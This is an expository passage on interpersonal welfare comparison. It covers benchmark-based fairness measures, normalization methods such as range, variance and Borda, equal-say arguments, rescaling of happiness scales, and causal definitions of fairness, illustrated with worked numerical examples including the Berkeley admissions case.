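| Both ill; £20,000 each | illness | £20,000 | £20,000 | neither |

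In the first two rows, changing the benchmark reverses who is worse off, although nothing about Ann or Bob has changed. The economists Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet, who have developed measures of this kind, see the reversal as the result of an ethical choice rather than a technical defect. They think analysts should choose the benchmark openly and defend their choice with principles of fairness.

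The middle rows show what such a defence could look like. When both are healthy on £20,000, the illness benchmark puts Ann far ahead of Bob. A government that used it might tax her to help him, simply because she dreads an illness she doesn't have. This gives anyone who thinks that healthy people with equal incomes have no claims on each other a reason to prefer the full-health benchmark.

A supporter of the illness benchmark can point to the last two rows. When both are ill on £20,000, the full-health benchmark counts Ann as worse off because she minds the illness more, and some people think each person is responsible for such differences in taste. No measure that respects people's own preferences can treat Ann and Bob as equally well off both whenever they are healthy on the same income and whenever they are ill on the same income. Ann is as well off ill on £20,000 as she would be healthy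 on £10,000, while Bob is as well off ill on £20,000 as he would be healthy on £18,000. If the two are equally well off when ill on £20,000, then Ann healthy on £10,000 is as well off as Bob healthy on £18,000. But equal treatment of the healthy would make her only as well off as Bob healthy on £10,000, which is a contradiction because Bob prefers the larger income. This way of escaping one impossibility theorem therefore runs into another, and the choice of benchmark determines which of the two fairness conditions is given up.

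Critics object that whoever picks the benchmark can pick the result, but in this example that is true only for some incomes. If both are ill and Bob has £20,000, Ann is worse off under either benchmark when her income is below £20,000, and better off under either when it is above £36,000. Another objection is to adding up the scores. Under the full-health benchmark, a pound adds 50p to Ann's score and 90p to Bob's while they are ill. Moving money from Ann to Bob therefore raises the total, even when Ann has the lower score. Fleurbaey and Maniquet avoid this by giving priority to whoever has the lowest score.

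The measure also ignores how people feel. Two people with the same preferences, income and health get the same score even if one is cheerful and the other miserable. The visitor's claim about his caste therefore makes no difference, since tenfold satisfaction would not change a score. But a real difference in happiness would not change it either, so a person who thinks happiness matters will not accept the measure, however carefully somebody chooses the benchmark.

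### Well-being without numbers

Much of the suspicion about comparing well-being between people arises because the unit and zero point of a utility scale can be chosen freely. If nobody can say what one unit of well-being is, any verdict that adds up such units looks arbitrary. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, argues that this inference rests on a confusion.

Suppose all the utility numbers in Sen's framework double. Either everybody has become twice as well off, or the analyst has halved the unit, as when 5 inches becomes 10 half-inches. The two cases produce the same numbers, as Sen observed in 1977. An invariance condition that theorists introduced to handle changes of unit therefore also restricts how a rule can treat real changes in people's lives.

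Nebel replaces the numbers with the properties they represent. The degree to which something is good for Ann is no more a number than her height is. An analyst in his framework states directly how these degrees relate. If she thinks levels are comparable between people, she puts everybody's degrees in a single order. If she thinks differences are comparable, she orders the gaps between degrees. If she thinks no comparison between people is possible, she gives each person a separate set of degrees. Her verdicts can't depend on the choice of unit because she doesn't have to choose one.

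This removes a restriction that seemed to follow from limited information. In Roberts's example, anyone who judged 8 and 14 to be as good as 10 and 10 had to judge 6 and 18 to be as good too, because moving from one pair to the other counted as a change of notation. Nebel treats the move as a real change in which the worse-off person loses and the better-off person gains. Someone can therefore accept 8 and 14 as equal to 10 and 10 but reject 6 and 18, without using any information that full comparability excludes.

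One of Nebel's examples shows where the value judgement enters instead. Suppose well-being has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one person is twice as well off as another. A rule gives each person a score of −e^(−v/λ) and adds up the scores. The person's well-being is v, and λ is a fixed amount of well-being that controls how quickly further gains lose importance as people become better off. Option A gives two people a well-being of 10 each, and option B gives them 5 and 20.

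| Unit | Option A | Option B | λ | Total for A | Total for B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 10 and 10 | 5 and 20 | 10 | −0.736 | −0.742 | A |
| half the size | 20 and 20 | 10 and 40 | 20 | −0.736 | −0.742 | A |
| original | 10 and 10 | 5 and 20 | 20 | −1.213 | −1.147 | B |

Halving the unit doubles every number, including λ, and leaves the verdict unchanged (second row). Doubling λ while keeping the unit reverses the verdict, because λ then stands for twice as much well-being (third row). A sceptic who calls the verdict arbitrary because the unit is arbitrary has confused these two changes.

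The sceptic can still ask why λ should be one amount and not another. Nebel compares λ to a constant in a law of physics. It is part of the ethical rule, and nothing in the structure of well-being determines which amount it should be. People who disagree about how much extra weight to give the badly off will disagree about λ, and no fact about anyone's well-being will settle that disagreement.

Nebel's approach even allows rules that add up gains without comparing well-being between people. One such rule expresses each person's gains and losses as multiples of a chosen gap in that person's well-being, then adds up the multiples. Sen's result for cardinal utility doesn't apply, because the rule breaks the invariance condition. But the choice of gaps determines how much one person's gains count against another's. If the visitor chose a gap for members of his caste a tenth the size of the one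 he would choose for them impartially, their gains would count ten times as much. He could no longer present this weighting as a report of how much they feel. He would have to defend it as an ethical principle, which is harder.

Nebel and List disagree about whether a simpler rule of this sort compares people. The rule sets a threshold in each person's ranking of the options, then ranks the options by how many people they put above their thresholds. List counts a shared dividing line as a kind of comparison between people, and shows that it is enough to make Arrow's conditions consistent. Nebel denies that the rule compares people, since we can say that one object is below the boiling point of water and another is heavier than a kilogram without comparing temperature with weight. On either view, somebody has to choose the thresholds.

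Invariance conditions might be defended in another way. If everybody were better off by the same amount in every option, perhaps nobody could tell, since people may be able to judge how well off someone is only by comparison with other lives. If a rule's rankings depended on that amount, nobody could know that they were right. Nebel replies that the correct ranking need not be knowable, and that the rule would rank many pairs of options the same way whatever the amount. He adds that people can have good reason to think one outcome better than another before they have measured anybody's well-being. He grants that rules without special amounts such as λ are simpler, and that this counts in their favour when other things are equal.

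His reply works better for a philosopher asking what is true than for an official who has to justify a decision to the people it harms. If two estimates of everybody's well-being fit all the evidence, but the official's rule favours a different policy under each, the evidence leaves the choice underdetermined in practice, as the relocation argument claims, even though nobody is confused about units.

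### When well-being has several parts

Since people disagree about which property to compare, one response is to include several. Pleasure, getting what one wants and the contemplation of beauty might all be parts of well-being. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, ask how such parts could be combined if they allow different kinds of measurement. Beauty may have only an ordinal scale, on which only the order is meaningful. The satisfaction of preferences may have an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius, where one rise can be twice another although 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Pleasure may have a ratio scale, like length, where 20 metres is twice as long as 10.

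An analyst could discard everything about pleasure except its order, or invent distances for beauty, for instance by counting how many options rank below each one. A theorem by the mathematician Anna Khmelnitskaya suggests that there is no better method. She assumes conditions like Arrow's, together with continuity and an invariance condition suited to each kind of scale, and she allows no comparisons between parts of well-being with different scales. Under these assumptions, one group of parts with the same kind of scale decides the whole ranking, and the others don't even break ties. If pleasure were that group, beauty would make no difference to how well anyone's life went, and it would be hard to see how it was part of well-being.

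Hedden and Nebel consider giving up continuity, but this tends to let a tiny change in one part outweigh any change in the others. They also don't want to compare the parts directly. They think it makes little sense to ask whether a person's knowledge is greater than her pleasure, whereas comparing two people's welfare at least involves the same kind of thing. They instead drop the invariance condition, for the reasons Nebel gives. An analyst may then choose a reference amount of pleasure and a reference gap in preference satisfaction, measure each part against its own reference, and add up the results.

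Many rules now become possible, and they can conflict. If Ann has more pleasure and Bob has more of what he wants, which of them is worse off may depend on the reference amounts. Hedden and Nebel expect further principles, justified in ways specific to the concept in question, to narrow the range of rules, but they accept that it may be indeterminate which rule applies. If it is indeterminate for well-being, two officials could know everything about Ann's and Bob's pleasures and desires and rank them in opposite ways without either being mistaken. The officials would have a value disagreement if each could give reasons for her weights. If neither could, the choice between their rankings would be arbitrary.

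## How the choice of normalization changes the result

Officials who ask people to score options from 0 to 100 learn something about how strongly each person prefers one option to another. They can't simply add up the scores, because one person's 60 may express a stronger feeling than another's 90. A normalization rescales each person's scores using only that person's scores, without any evidence about how one person's feelings compare with another's. Several normalizations are in use, and they can select different options from the same scores.

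### Range, variance and rank

Range normalization puts each person's worst option at 0 and best option at 1. If uᵢ(x) is person i's original score for option x, and minᵢ and maxᵢ are that person's lowest and highest scores, the new score is

sᵢ(x) = (uᵢ(x) − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

This method treats people equally by counting the distance from each person's worst option to their best as one point, so nobody can add more than one point to the gap between two options.

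Variance normalization gives everyone's scores the same spread. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation σᵢ, the square root of the average squared distance between a person's scores and their mean mᵢ. The new score is

zᵢ(x) = (uᵢ(x) − mᵢ) / σᵢ

Equality here depends on every option, including those in the middle. Subtracting the mean shifts all of a person's scores by the same amount, so it can't affect which option wins, and the calculations below leave it out.

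The Borda count keeps only the order of each person's scores. It replaces person i's score for option x with rᵢ(x), the number of options that person i ranks below x. Each step down a ranking then counts the same for everyone, however large the gap between the original scores.

Suppose Ann and Ben share a garden and have four plans for it.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's score | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
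| Ben's score | 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Total, range | **1.10** | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0 |
| Total, variance | 2.24 | **2.42** | 2.12 | 0 |
| Total, Borda | **4** | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Both sets of scores already run from 0 to 1, so range normalization leaves them unchanged and A wins. Variance normalization divides each person's scores by their standard deviation, which is 0.5 for Ann and about 0.413 for Ben. This doubles Ann's scores but multiplies Ben's by 2.42, so B wins. Ben's scores have the smaller spread because three of them are close together near the bottom. Ann's have the largest spread possible for scores between 0 and 1, because half of them are at each end. Variance normalization therefore gives the smallest gap between best and worst to people who, like Ann, divide the options into two equal groups.

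The first two methods differ only in w, the number of points on Ann's scale that they treat as equal to one point on Ben's. A has a total of 1 + 0.1w, B has w and C has 1 + 0.05w. B wins if w is above 1.11, and A wins if it is below. Range normalization sets w at 1, so A wins, while variance normalization sets it at 1.21, so B wins. C and D cannot win at any positive w, so Ann and Ben can rule them out without agreeing on a normalization.

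### How rejected options affect the result

If A and B are the only plans, range and variance normalization both produce a tie. With two options, each person's scores have only one gap, and either method makes that gap the same size for everyone who isn't indifferent, so adding up the rescaled scores gives the same result as a majority vote. Condorcet's three voters, whose majorities run in a circle, would therefore produce the same circle under either method if they took the options two at a time. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) proves that every method of this kind can produce such circles if the analyst rescales the scores separately for each decision.

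Under variance normalization, removing plan D makes A the winner instead of B, by 2.35 to 2.29, even though Ben ranks D last and Ann ranks it joint last. Listing B twice under two names also makes A the winner, by 2.26 to 2.14. Neither change affects what Ann or Ben thinks of A or B.

These methods therefore violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. But rules that satisfy this condition can also rely on other options. For example, a utilitarian who knows only the order of utility differences needs a further option to add up people's losses. Roberts distinguishes this from the Borda count. The utilitarian uses the further option to help measure a quantity that the comparisons already determine, while the Borda count uses other options to estimate a quantity that nobody has measured.

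There is a reason to guess that the gaps are equal when an official wants the largest total utility but has only people's rankings. She could cautiously rank one option above another only when nobody prefers the other, but that would leave most real choices undecided. Alternatively, she can estimate the missing differences. From rankings alone, she has no reason to expect the gap between someone's first and second options to be larger than the gap between the second and third, so her best estimate makes all such gaps equal. Adding up these estimates gives the Borda count. The estimate is poor for Ben, whose actual gaps are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, because the method gives A credit for being his second choice although he likes it barely more than his last.

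### Independence and comparisons between people

Range normalization and the Borda count satisfy all of Arrow's conditions except independence, and neither needs a common scale of well-being as an input. Many theorists have concluded that comparing people's well-being and giving up independence are two separate ways out of Arrow's theorem. But Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, argues that giving up independence helps because it allows comparisons between people.

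If Ben multiplies his scores by 50 and adds 7, they become 12, 57, 9.5 and 7. Plan A is still a tenth of the way from his worst option to his best, and the same would be true after any other change of unit and zero. Plan A is Ann's best option, so it takes her further up her range than it takes Ben up his. This compares the two people without assuming a common unit. A cardinal scale for each person's preferences is enough to make the comparison.

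Under independence, a rule can't generally use this comparison, because a person's best and worst options may lie outside the pair being ranked. Baccelli points out that range normalization needs only a small exception to independence, which lets the ranking of two options depend on the size of each person's range as well as on the scores for those two options. The Borda count needs a similar exception for the number of options that each person places between the two. It compares positions in rankings, which Baccelli regards as personal data other than welfare.

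Another option keeps independence without requiring a common unit. If each person's well-being is always positive and has a true zero, a rule can multiply people's utilities together. Suppose option x gives two people utilities of 2 and 9, and option y gives them 4 and 5. The products are 18 and 20, so y wins. Doubling the first person's numbers gives 36 and 40, and y still wins, because changing anyone's unit multiplies both products by the same amount. The rule compares proportional gains, which don't depend on the units. Baccelli takes this to show that the choice between comparability and independence was never a strict dilemma, because measuring each person's well-being separately but more richly can also avoid it.

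The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond, whom Baccelli quotes, accept that social choice always involves comparing something, but doubt that the point is very profound, since even picking a dictator requires a comparison. Baccelli replies that the escapes from Arrow's theorem share a more specific premise, that Arrow's full set of conditions forces a rule to ignore too much of what is known about people. He argues only that theorists should stop treating the removal of the independence condition as a way to avoid comparisons, not that the condition is bad.

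His analysis helps to locate the value judgement in a normalization. A is a tenth of the way up Ben's range, which is a fact about his scores. The value judgement is the further claim that a tenth of Ben's range should count as much as a tenth of Ann's, which the scores can't establish.

### The argument for equal say

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues defend variance normalization by arguing that it gives everyone an equal say. They mainly discuss a person who is unsure which moral theory is true and wants to weigh the theories' verdicts against each other, but they think their arguments are also relevant to comparisons between people. Under their principle of equal say, theories that the person finds equally credible should have equal influence on her decisions. The analogous principle for Ann and Ben is that neither should have more influence merely because of the shape of their preferences.

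The table shows six candidate methods applied to Ann and Ben. Each method rescales the scores so that a chosen statistic is the same for both people.

| Statistic made equal | Ann | Ben | Weight of Ben's unit (w) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| best minus worst (range) | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | A |
| standard deviation (variance) | 0.5 | 0.413 | 1.21 | B |
| average gap between two options | 0.667 | 0.508 | 1.31 | B |
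| average distance from the median | 0.5 | 0.263 | 1.90 | B |
| mean minus worst | 0.5 | 0.288 | 1.74 | B |
| best minus mean | 0.5 | 0.713 | 0.70 | A |

Sen and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli raised the last two methods to show that range normalization was one arbitrary choice among several. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject both for treating mirror-image preferences differently. Equalising the mean minus the worst score gives Ben a weight of 1.74, because he loves one plan and cares little for the others. If his preferences were reversed, so that he hated B and was fairly content with the rest, his weight would fall to 0.70. It is hard to see why loving one option should give him more than twice the influence of hating one.

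They argue against range normalization with an example about moral theories. Sophie gives 99 per cent credence to a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She gives 1 per cent to a strict theory that divides all acts into permissible and forbidden, and forbids every lie. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. Range normalization makes the lie as bad on the strict theory as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the utilitarian one. The strict theory therefore outweighs the utilitarian one, and would do so even if her credence in it were 0.000001 per cent. Ann's preferences also divide the options into two groups, but the effect is much smaller in her case.

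Several methods remain after these examples, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues offer two formal arguments. The first assumes that someone who is indifferent between all the options has no influence, and that a person's influence grows with the distance of their scores from complete indifference. People then have equal influence when their scores are equally far from indifference, so the result depends on how distance is measured. If each option is an axis on a graph, the straight-line distance from the nearest set of equal scores is proportional to the standard deviation, which supports variance normalization. Adding up the distances along each axis supports the method based on the median. Counting only the largest distance along any axis supports range normalization.

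In the second argument, a theory's say is a kind of voting power. Suppose an analyst gives one theory a tiny amount of extra weight, without knowing what the other theories will recommend. If a theory's say is the chance that this extra weight changes the decision, equal say requires the average gap in value between two options to be the same for every theory. If its say also depends on how much better the new decision is according to that theory, equal say requires variance normalization. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find the second definition more natural. They tentatively prefer variance normalization because it is the only method that both lines of argument can support.

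A collaborator on this research was less satisfied, writing in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that "in a certain sense, this work failed". The essay points out that if a normalization respects unanimous preferences and avoids a dictator, it can neither satisfy independence nor be immune to lying. For example, Ben could turn A's victory under range normalization into a tie by pretending that A and C are worthless to him.

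The most serious objection to equal say is that some people have more at stake. If Ann has a severe nut allergy and Ben slightly prefers walnut cake, rescaling their scores for tonight's dessert could give his preference the same weight as her safety. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues avoid this by normalizing across all the decisions that might arise. The dessert options would then span a tiny part of Ben's range of scores and a large part of Ann's. But someone must decide which decisions might arise and how likely each one is, and such details can change the winner, as the example of listing plan B twice shows. For a single decision-maker, they propose using the probabilities she would assign before learning anything about the world. A group would need a shared set of probabilities. They accept that their method is hard to apply because they are looking for a standard of correct choice, which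 need not be a practical procedure.

Another objection is that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, so a theory on which little is at stake should have little influence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether giving theories equal influence reveals anything about how they really compare. They think it can still be useful for stopping a theory on which the stakes are enormous from deciding everything, or for reaching a decision when there is no fact about how theories compare. The objection has less force for Ann and Ben, who can reasonably complain of unfair treatment. For them the harder question is whether fairness means equal influence or influence in proportion to need.

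The argument therefore narrows the choice without settling it. The mirror-image test gives a reason to reject two methods regardless of who wants which plan. The last step is weaker, because Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that straight-line distance is not obviously the right measure. They note that it treats all directions alike and that "mathematical taste" might lead someone to prefer it, but these reasons are unlikely to persuade Ann to give up her garden.

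### What people infer from rankings

The Borda count assumes equal steps between ranks, but officials could instead ask what people infer from a ranking. In *Interpreting the Will of the People*, Ambuehl and Bernheim (2021) had 405 students in Zurich act as an official choosing for five other people. In most of the decisions, the five were online workers, and each option assigned five tasks among them. In others, the students directed a 30-franc donation to a Swiss political party on behalf of five citizens. The students saw how each person ranked the options, but abstract symbols stood for the options, so the students couldn't favour the one they liked. One student in four had a real group whose outcome could depend on the choice.

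The researchers inferred each student's rule from 17 sets of rankings of three options. Many possible rules give an option 1 point for each first place, s points for each second place and 0 for each last place. If s is 0, only first places count. If s is 0.5, the rule is the Borda count, and a higher s puts more weight on sparing people their last choice. In one set, four people ranked C first, B second and A last, while the fifth ranked A first, B second and C last. C scores 4 and B scores 5s, so a student who picks the compromise B over C, the favourite of four of the five, must be using an s of at least 0.8.

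Very few students followed the majority. Most behaved as if they were awarding points, and more than 60 per cent used an s above 0.5. The two most common rules were the Borda count and one that came close to minimising the number of last places. The rules students used for work tasks also predicted their donation choices well. Supplementary experiments with members of the public in the United States and Sweden produced similar results.

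Ambuehl and Bernheim also tested whether unavailable options affected students' choices. In some rounds, students couldn't choose one of the ranked options. This made little difference when the option still appeared in the rankings, but choices often changed when the researchers removed it from the rankings as well. The students seem to have used its position as evidence of how strongly people felt. Ranking an option below one that nearly everyone dislikes suggests a strong objection, and deleting the disliked option removes that evidence. These results suggest that many people reject independence in practice, for much the same reason as Roberts's utilitarian who estimates differences from rankings.

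Students also predicted how much pay workers would demand for their first, second and third choices of task. These predictions correlated with the points the students awarded, but the students also seemed to give substantial weight to the ranks themselves, whatever the setting. The paper's 2024 revision, *Social preferences over ordinal outcomes*, concludes that people care about ranks both for their own sake and as clues to strength of preference. A student may therefore use a high s because she thinks last places are especially painful or because she thinks it unfair to give anyone a last choice. Research on workers' feelings could correct her belief about pain but not her view of fairness. The experiment also doesn't show whether to use range or variance normalization, because the students saw no scores.

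### Rescaling answers about happiness

All the calculations for Ann and Ben treat equal steps in a person's score as equally valuable to that person, so the step from 0 to 0.5 is worth as much to Ben as the step from 0.5 to 1. Such scores can be derived from a person's choices between lotteries, but they may partly reflect how cautious the person is. People can also report their happiness directly in surveys, but economists have argued for years about how to interpret the answers.

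Suppose a survey offers the answers "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy", which researchers score as 1, 2 and 3. In one town everyone answers "pretty happy", for an average of 2. In another, 40 per cent answer "not too happy" and 60 per cent "very happy", for an average of 2.2. If the researchers instead score "pretty happy" as 2.5, the first town's average rises to 2.5 and it ranks as the happier town. Both scorings preserve the order of the answers, which is all the survey establishes.

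The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang made a broader criticism in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019). Survey answers sort people into bands, and happiness can vary within each band. A common method assumes that happiness in each group follows a bell curve, and estimates its mean μ and standard deviation σ. Suppose the first group has μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, while the second has μ = 0.8 and σ = 1. The first group is happier on average. But if true happiness is eᵘ at scale value u, the averages are e^(μ + σ²/2), or 3.08 and 3.67, and the second group is happier. Whenever the two standard deviations differ, a strong enough stretch at the top or bottom of the scale can reverse the ranking. Bond and Lang reversed standard results in nine prominent areas of happiness research by rescaling in this way.

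In their reply, *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (2020), Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik showed that changing the scores attached to answers can reverse a finding only under certain conditions, which researchers can test. For example, if the second town had at least as many people as the first at or above every point on the scale, no relabelling could make it less happy on average. Where a reversal is possible, it often requires that some steps on the scale mean far more to people than others. They cited evidence that people space their answers roughly evenly. In German household data, they found reversals impossible or implausible for almost all the factors they examined.

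Even if everyone spaces answers evenly, Ann may call a good day a 9 where Ben would call it a 7. To study this problem, Daniel Benjamin and colleagues gave more than 3,000 online respondents calibration questions that everyone should answer identically if they use the scale the same way (*Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, 2023). The answers differed substantially, and the differences were related to demographics. Correcting for them changed some findings about well-being but not others. The correction depends on the assumption that people who give high numbers on the calibration questions also inflate reports of their own happiness, which is plausible but hard to check directly.

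Research of this kind can bring the two normalization methods to the same result. Suppose careful questioning showed that Ben's score for plan A should have been 0.3 instead of 0.1. Both methods would then favour A over B, by 1.30 to 1.00 under range normalization and by 2.75 to 2.51 under variance normalization. Ann and Ben could then choose plan A for the garden even if they still disagreed about which method was fairer.

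If the figure really is 0.1, how much more they could learn from data depends on what they want w to represent. If w is how strongly Ben feels compared with Ann, calibration questions provide some evidence about it, and a normalization is only a substitute for better information. An estimate that put w between 1.2 and 2 would be enough to choose B. But if w is the influence that Ben ought to have, further surveys of his feelings won't determine it, and Ann can accept every measurement and still argue that w should be 1.

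## Which parts of a causal graph are factual and which are value judgements

Better data about Ben's feelings could lead two normalizations to the same winner. But causal knowledge can't reconcile the conflicting criteria in the COMPAS dispute, because their conflict is mathematical. It can still give people a reason to care about one disparity more than another.

Suppose researchers found that both groups of defendants offend equally often, but that the police arrest members of one group more readily. A critic would then have a new reason to reject Northpointe's defence, since equal predictive values would show only that the score predicts arrests equally well in both groups. A court might also respond by asking for a different score. If researchers could record offending directly, the base rates would be equal, and a score that predicted offending could have the same error rates in both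 groups.

### Defining fairness by causes

The usual example is graduate admission to the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020), a critique of causal methods, reports that Berkeley accepted 44 per cent of the men who applied and 35 per cent of the women, but that within departments the gap vanished or slightly favoured women. Women had applied more often to departments with many applicants for each place.

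A simplified example shows how much depends on the causal graph. A university has one department that admits 20 per cent of its applicants and another that admits 60 per cent, and each admits women and men at the same rate. Of 100 women, 80 apply to the more selective department and 20 to the other. Of 100 men, 20 apply to the more selective department and 80 to the other. The university therefore admits 16 + 12 = 28 women and 4 + 48 = 52 men, a gap of 24 percentage points.

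*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) puts several definitions of fairness that apply to such a gap in a common notation. Counterfactual fairness requires that each applicant would get the same decision if her sex had been different and everything it influences had changed with it. In symbols, dᵢ(a) = dᵢ(a′), where dᵢ(a) is the decision about person i when the protected attribute has the value a. A weaker version requires only that the average decision be the same under both values. If sex influences the choice of department, the 100 women would have applied as the men did had they been men, and 52 of them would have got in instead of 28, so the university fails both versions.

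A path-specific effect is the part of an attribute's influence that passes along a chosen path in the causal graph. Let mᵢ(a) be the department that person i would choose if her sex were a. Then dᵢ(a′, mᵢ(a)) is the decision she would get if the committee read a different sex on her form but she kept her original choice of department. If only the form changes, 28 women still get in, because each department admits both sexes at the same rate. If the form stays the same but the women choose departments as they would have as men, 52 get in. The whole gap therefore comes through the choice of department.

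Whether a gap of this kind is discriminatory also depends on which variables are labelled "resolving". *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) calls a variable resolving if the protected attribute influences it in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if some causal route runs from the attribute to the decision without passing through a resolving variable. People who disagree about which variables are resolving can therefore reach different verdicts on the same 200 applications.

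| What links sex and department | Is the path through department permissible? | Unfair gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sex influences the choice of department | no | 24 points |
| Sex influences the choice of department | yes | 0 |
| Only the way applicants entered the data | there is no such path | 0 |

The last row could arise as follows. Suppose 400 women and 400 men applied, with half of each sex applying to each department, so that 40 per cent of each sex got in. An archive later kept 80 of the women's applications to the selective department and 20 of their applications to the other one, and reversed those numbers for men. In the 200 surviving files, the admission rate is 28 per cent for women and 52 per cent for men, although sex had no influence on anybody's choice and the university admitted women and men equally often.

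That zero would be less reassuring if nobody had lost any files and the university had instead invited only these 200 people to apply, out of 800 whose preferences had nothing to do with their sex. There would still be no causal route from sex to an applicant's preferred department, so a test restricted to applicants would find nothing unfair, even though the invitations treated women and men differently. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a fairness criterion can miss unfairness in how people came to be subject to the decision.

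People who disagree about which statistical criterion is right could also disagree in the same way about which variables to label as resolving. Kilbertus and colleagues explain that their criterion becomes a causal counterpart of equal decisions across groups if no variable is resolving, and of equal error rates if the true outcome is the only resolving variable. They still present the change of question as progress, because it makes people argue about how the data arose.

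Somebody must also decide how to treat a route that has no label. On what Kilbertus and colleagues call the sceptical view, every route from the protected attribute is suspect unless a resolving variable justifies it. On the benevolent view, every route is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy, such as a name, that people have agreed should not affect the decision. If a committee has never discussed the choice of department, a 24-point gap needs explaining on the sceptical view but not on the benevolent one.

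### Arrows and unmeasured causes

Whether sex influences the choice of department and whether it directly influences the committee are both questions of fact. The university could give the committee pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, or compare the choices of pupils who received different advice at school. The order of events also rules out some arrows, since a decision in April can't influence an application from the previous December.

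Existing records may not settle the matter. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that even when everyone agrees which variables are resolving, no criterion based only on observed data can generally determine whether the most accurate predictor shows unresolved discrimination. Their proof uses two graphs that can produce identical data, though only one contains an unresolved route.

This result is limited, because the two graphs it relies on can produce the same data only if an assumption called faithfulness fails. Faithfulness rules out cases where two variables look unrelated because effects along different routes cancel exactly. If it holds, along with some other conditions, data can sometimes reveal unresolved discrimination. Kilbertus and colleagues think that such cancellations occur naturally in the design of predictors, where an engineer may tune a formula until one influence offsets another.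 The theorem also applies only to a fixed set of observations, and it doesn't rule out learning more from new ones. An investigator who found the 600 missing applications would know that the gap came from the archive.

A different problem arises when the records omit an important cause, such as exam results. The less selective department admitted 48 of the 80 men who applied and 12 of the 20 women, which is 60 per cent of each group. Suppose that 40 of the men and 15 of the women had strong exam results, and that the department admitted 90 per cent of the strong men and 30 per cent of the weak ones. By the same standard it should have admitted 15 women, so the equal overall rates conceal a bias against women.

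Exam results would settle the point if the university still had them. Without them, an analyst can run a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how large a hidden difference would have to be to change the verdict. Here, every 10 points by which the women's share of strong applicants exceeds the men's would conceal 6 points of unequal treatment. If nobody thinks the difference could be more than 5 points, the hidden bias is at most 3 points. *Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work by Fawkes and colleagues showing that causal fairness conclusions can be sensitive to assumptions about unmeasured causes.

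Values affect this research too, since someone decides which arrows are worth testing and how much evidence is enough. But whether the department held women to a higher standard doesn't depend on what anyone thinks women deserve. Someone who dislikes the answer can ask for better data, and will sometimes have to concede when the data arrive.

### Permissible paths

Suppose everyone agrees that sex influences the choice of department and that the whole gap arises in this way. They can still disagree about whether the gap is unfair. One person thinks the applicants made their own choices, which the university should respect. Another thinks a public university should not offer the fewest places per applicant in the subjects that women tend to prefer. More data on admission rates can't settle this disagreement, because neither person has made a claim about those rates.

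Evidence can still change what they are arguing about. Suppose researchers find that teachers steered girls away from the less selective department, and that without this steering only 50 of the 100 women would have applied to the more selective one. The university would then have admitted 10 + 30 = 40 women, so steering accounts for 12 of the 24 points. The defender of free choice has no reason to defend the steering, since it interfered with the choices he wants to respect. If both people accept the finding, their dispute over women's choices narrows to the other 12 points. They may still disagree about whether a university should make up for what schools did, but that disagreement would be about responsibility rather than women's preferences.

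American discrimination law already makes distinctions of this kind. A practice that looks neutral but harms one group more than another may be lawful if it serves a "business necessity", meaning that it is relevant to the job. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) express this idea in causal terms by dividing an observed gap into the parts that different mechanisms produce, then adding up the parts that business necessity does not cover. They prove that statistical measures alone can't separate these mechanisms, even with unlimited data.

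Plečko and Bareinboim propose that engineers develop methods for detecting bias, while legal experts, social scientists and policymakers study its origins and say which norms apply. Causal graphs could give the two groups the common language they need. Plečko and Bareinboim also offer a simplified template that sorts variables by role and needs fewer assumptions than a full graph, so that the groups have fewer arrows to agree on. In the admissions example, an engineer could report that 24 points come through department choice and leave a tribunal to decide whether that is acceptable.

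Mitchell and colleagues also think causal language can make value judgements more explicit, because someone has to designate each path as acceptable or unacceptable. A member of the public who has no view on whether false positive rates should be equal may well have one on whether a university can excuse a gender gap by pointing to what women chose to study. A labelled path therefore compares well with a choice between error rates as a way to make value assumptions visible, provided that the label appears in the published report and not just in the analyst's files.

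### What a variable such as race contains

The division of labour works only if everybody knows what the variables in the graph stand for. Some choices about variables are openly moral. Mitchell and colleagues point out that American credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, depending on its type. An old bankruptcy may still help predict who will repay a loan, so the rule must rest on a view about how long a bankruptcy should count against someone, rather than on accuracy.

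Race and sex raise a harder problem, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann explain through modularity, the assumption that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that could change without affecting the others. The calculation of the direct effect relied on this assumption, because it combined a man's sex with the department the same person would have chosen as a woman. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this treats sex as a trait that exists on its own, like shoe size, and then causes things in society.

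Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. For comparison, being a landlord doesn't cause a person to have tenants, because letting property to tenants is what makes him a landlord. Nobody could measure the effect of being a landlord while holding the number of tenants at zero. Similarly, if part of being a woman in some society is being expected to study certain subjects, a calculation that removes the expectation but keeps the sex is no longer about women as that society knows them.

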